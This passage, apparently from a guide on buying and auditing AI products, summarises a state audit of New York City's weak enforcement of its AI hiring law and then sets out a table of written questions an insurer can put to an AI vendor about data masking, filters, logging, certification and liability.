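Official checking was weak for the first two years. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city's enforcement agency had found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The city relied on complaints to discover violations, yet 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to its hotline never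 reached the right agency.

The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and plans to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. This is better than reading summaries, because an investigator who watches a tool rank applicants can find out how much the ranking counts. A company buying an AI product can also ask for a demonstration before it signs.

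### Questions for a vendor

The insurer should put its questions in writing and attach the answers to the contract. Vendors will not be able to answer every question well. A vendor that admits it has no recall figures for German, and lets the insurer run its own test, may be a better choice than one that claims to mask everything.

| Question | What a poor answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Which features and agents does masking cover, and can we see the prompt as it reaches the model? | "All sensitive data is protected by our trust layer." |
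| What are the detector's recall and false positive rate on data like ours, in each of our languages? | One accuracy figure, with no test set or language |
| Which model providers receive our data, and what exceptions apply to zero retention? | "Our partners never store anything," with no contract terms |
| When a filter finds something, does it block, rewrite, warn or only log? | "It detects toxicity." |
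| Can we run our own documents and attacks through the product before we sign? | A prepared demonstration |
| What happens to a request when a check fails or times out? | "That doesn't happen." |
| Which requests and actions leave no log entry, and can we choose the sample we inspect? | "Everything is logged," or a sample the vendor picked |
| Which agent, tools, model version and data flows did the certificate cover, and what did the latest retest find? | A logo, or a scope such as "the platform" |
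| Who chose and paid the auditor, and did the auditor collect any evidence independently? | "We are fully certified." |
| How much notice will we get before you change a model, filter or default setting? | "We are always improving the product." |
| What will you pay if your control fails, and how soon will you tell us? | A link to the standard terms |
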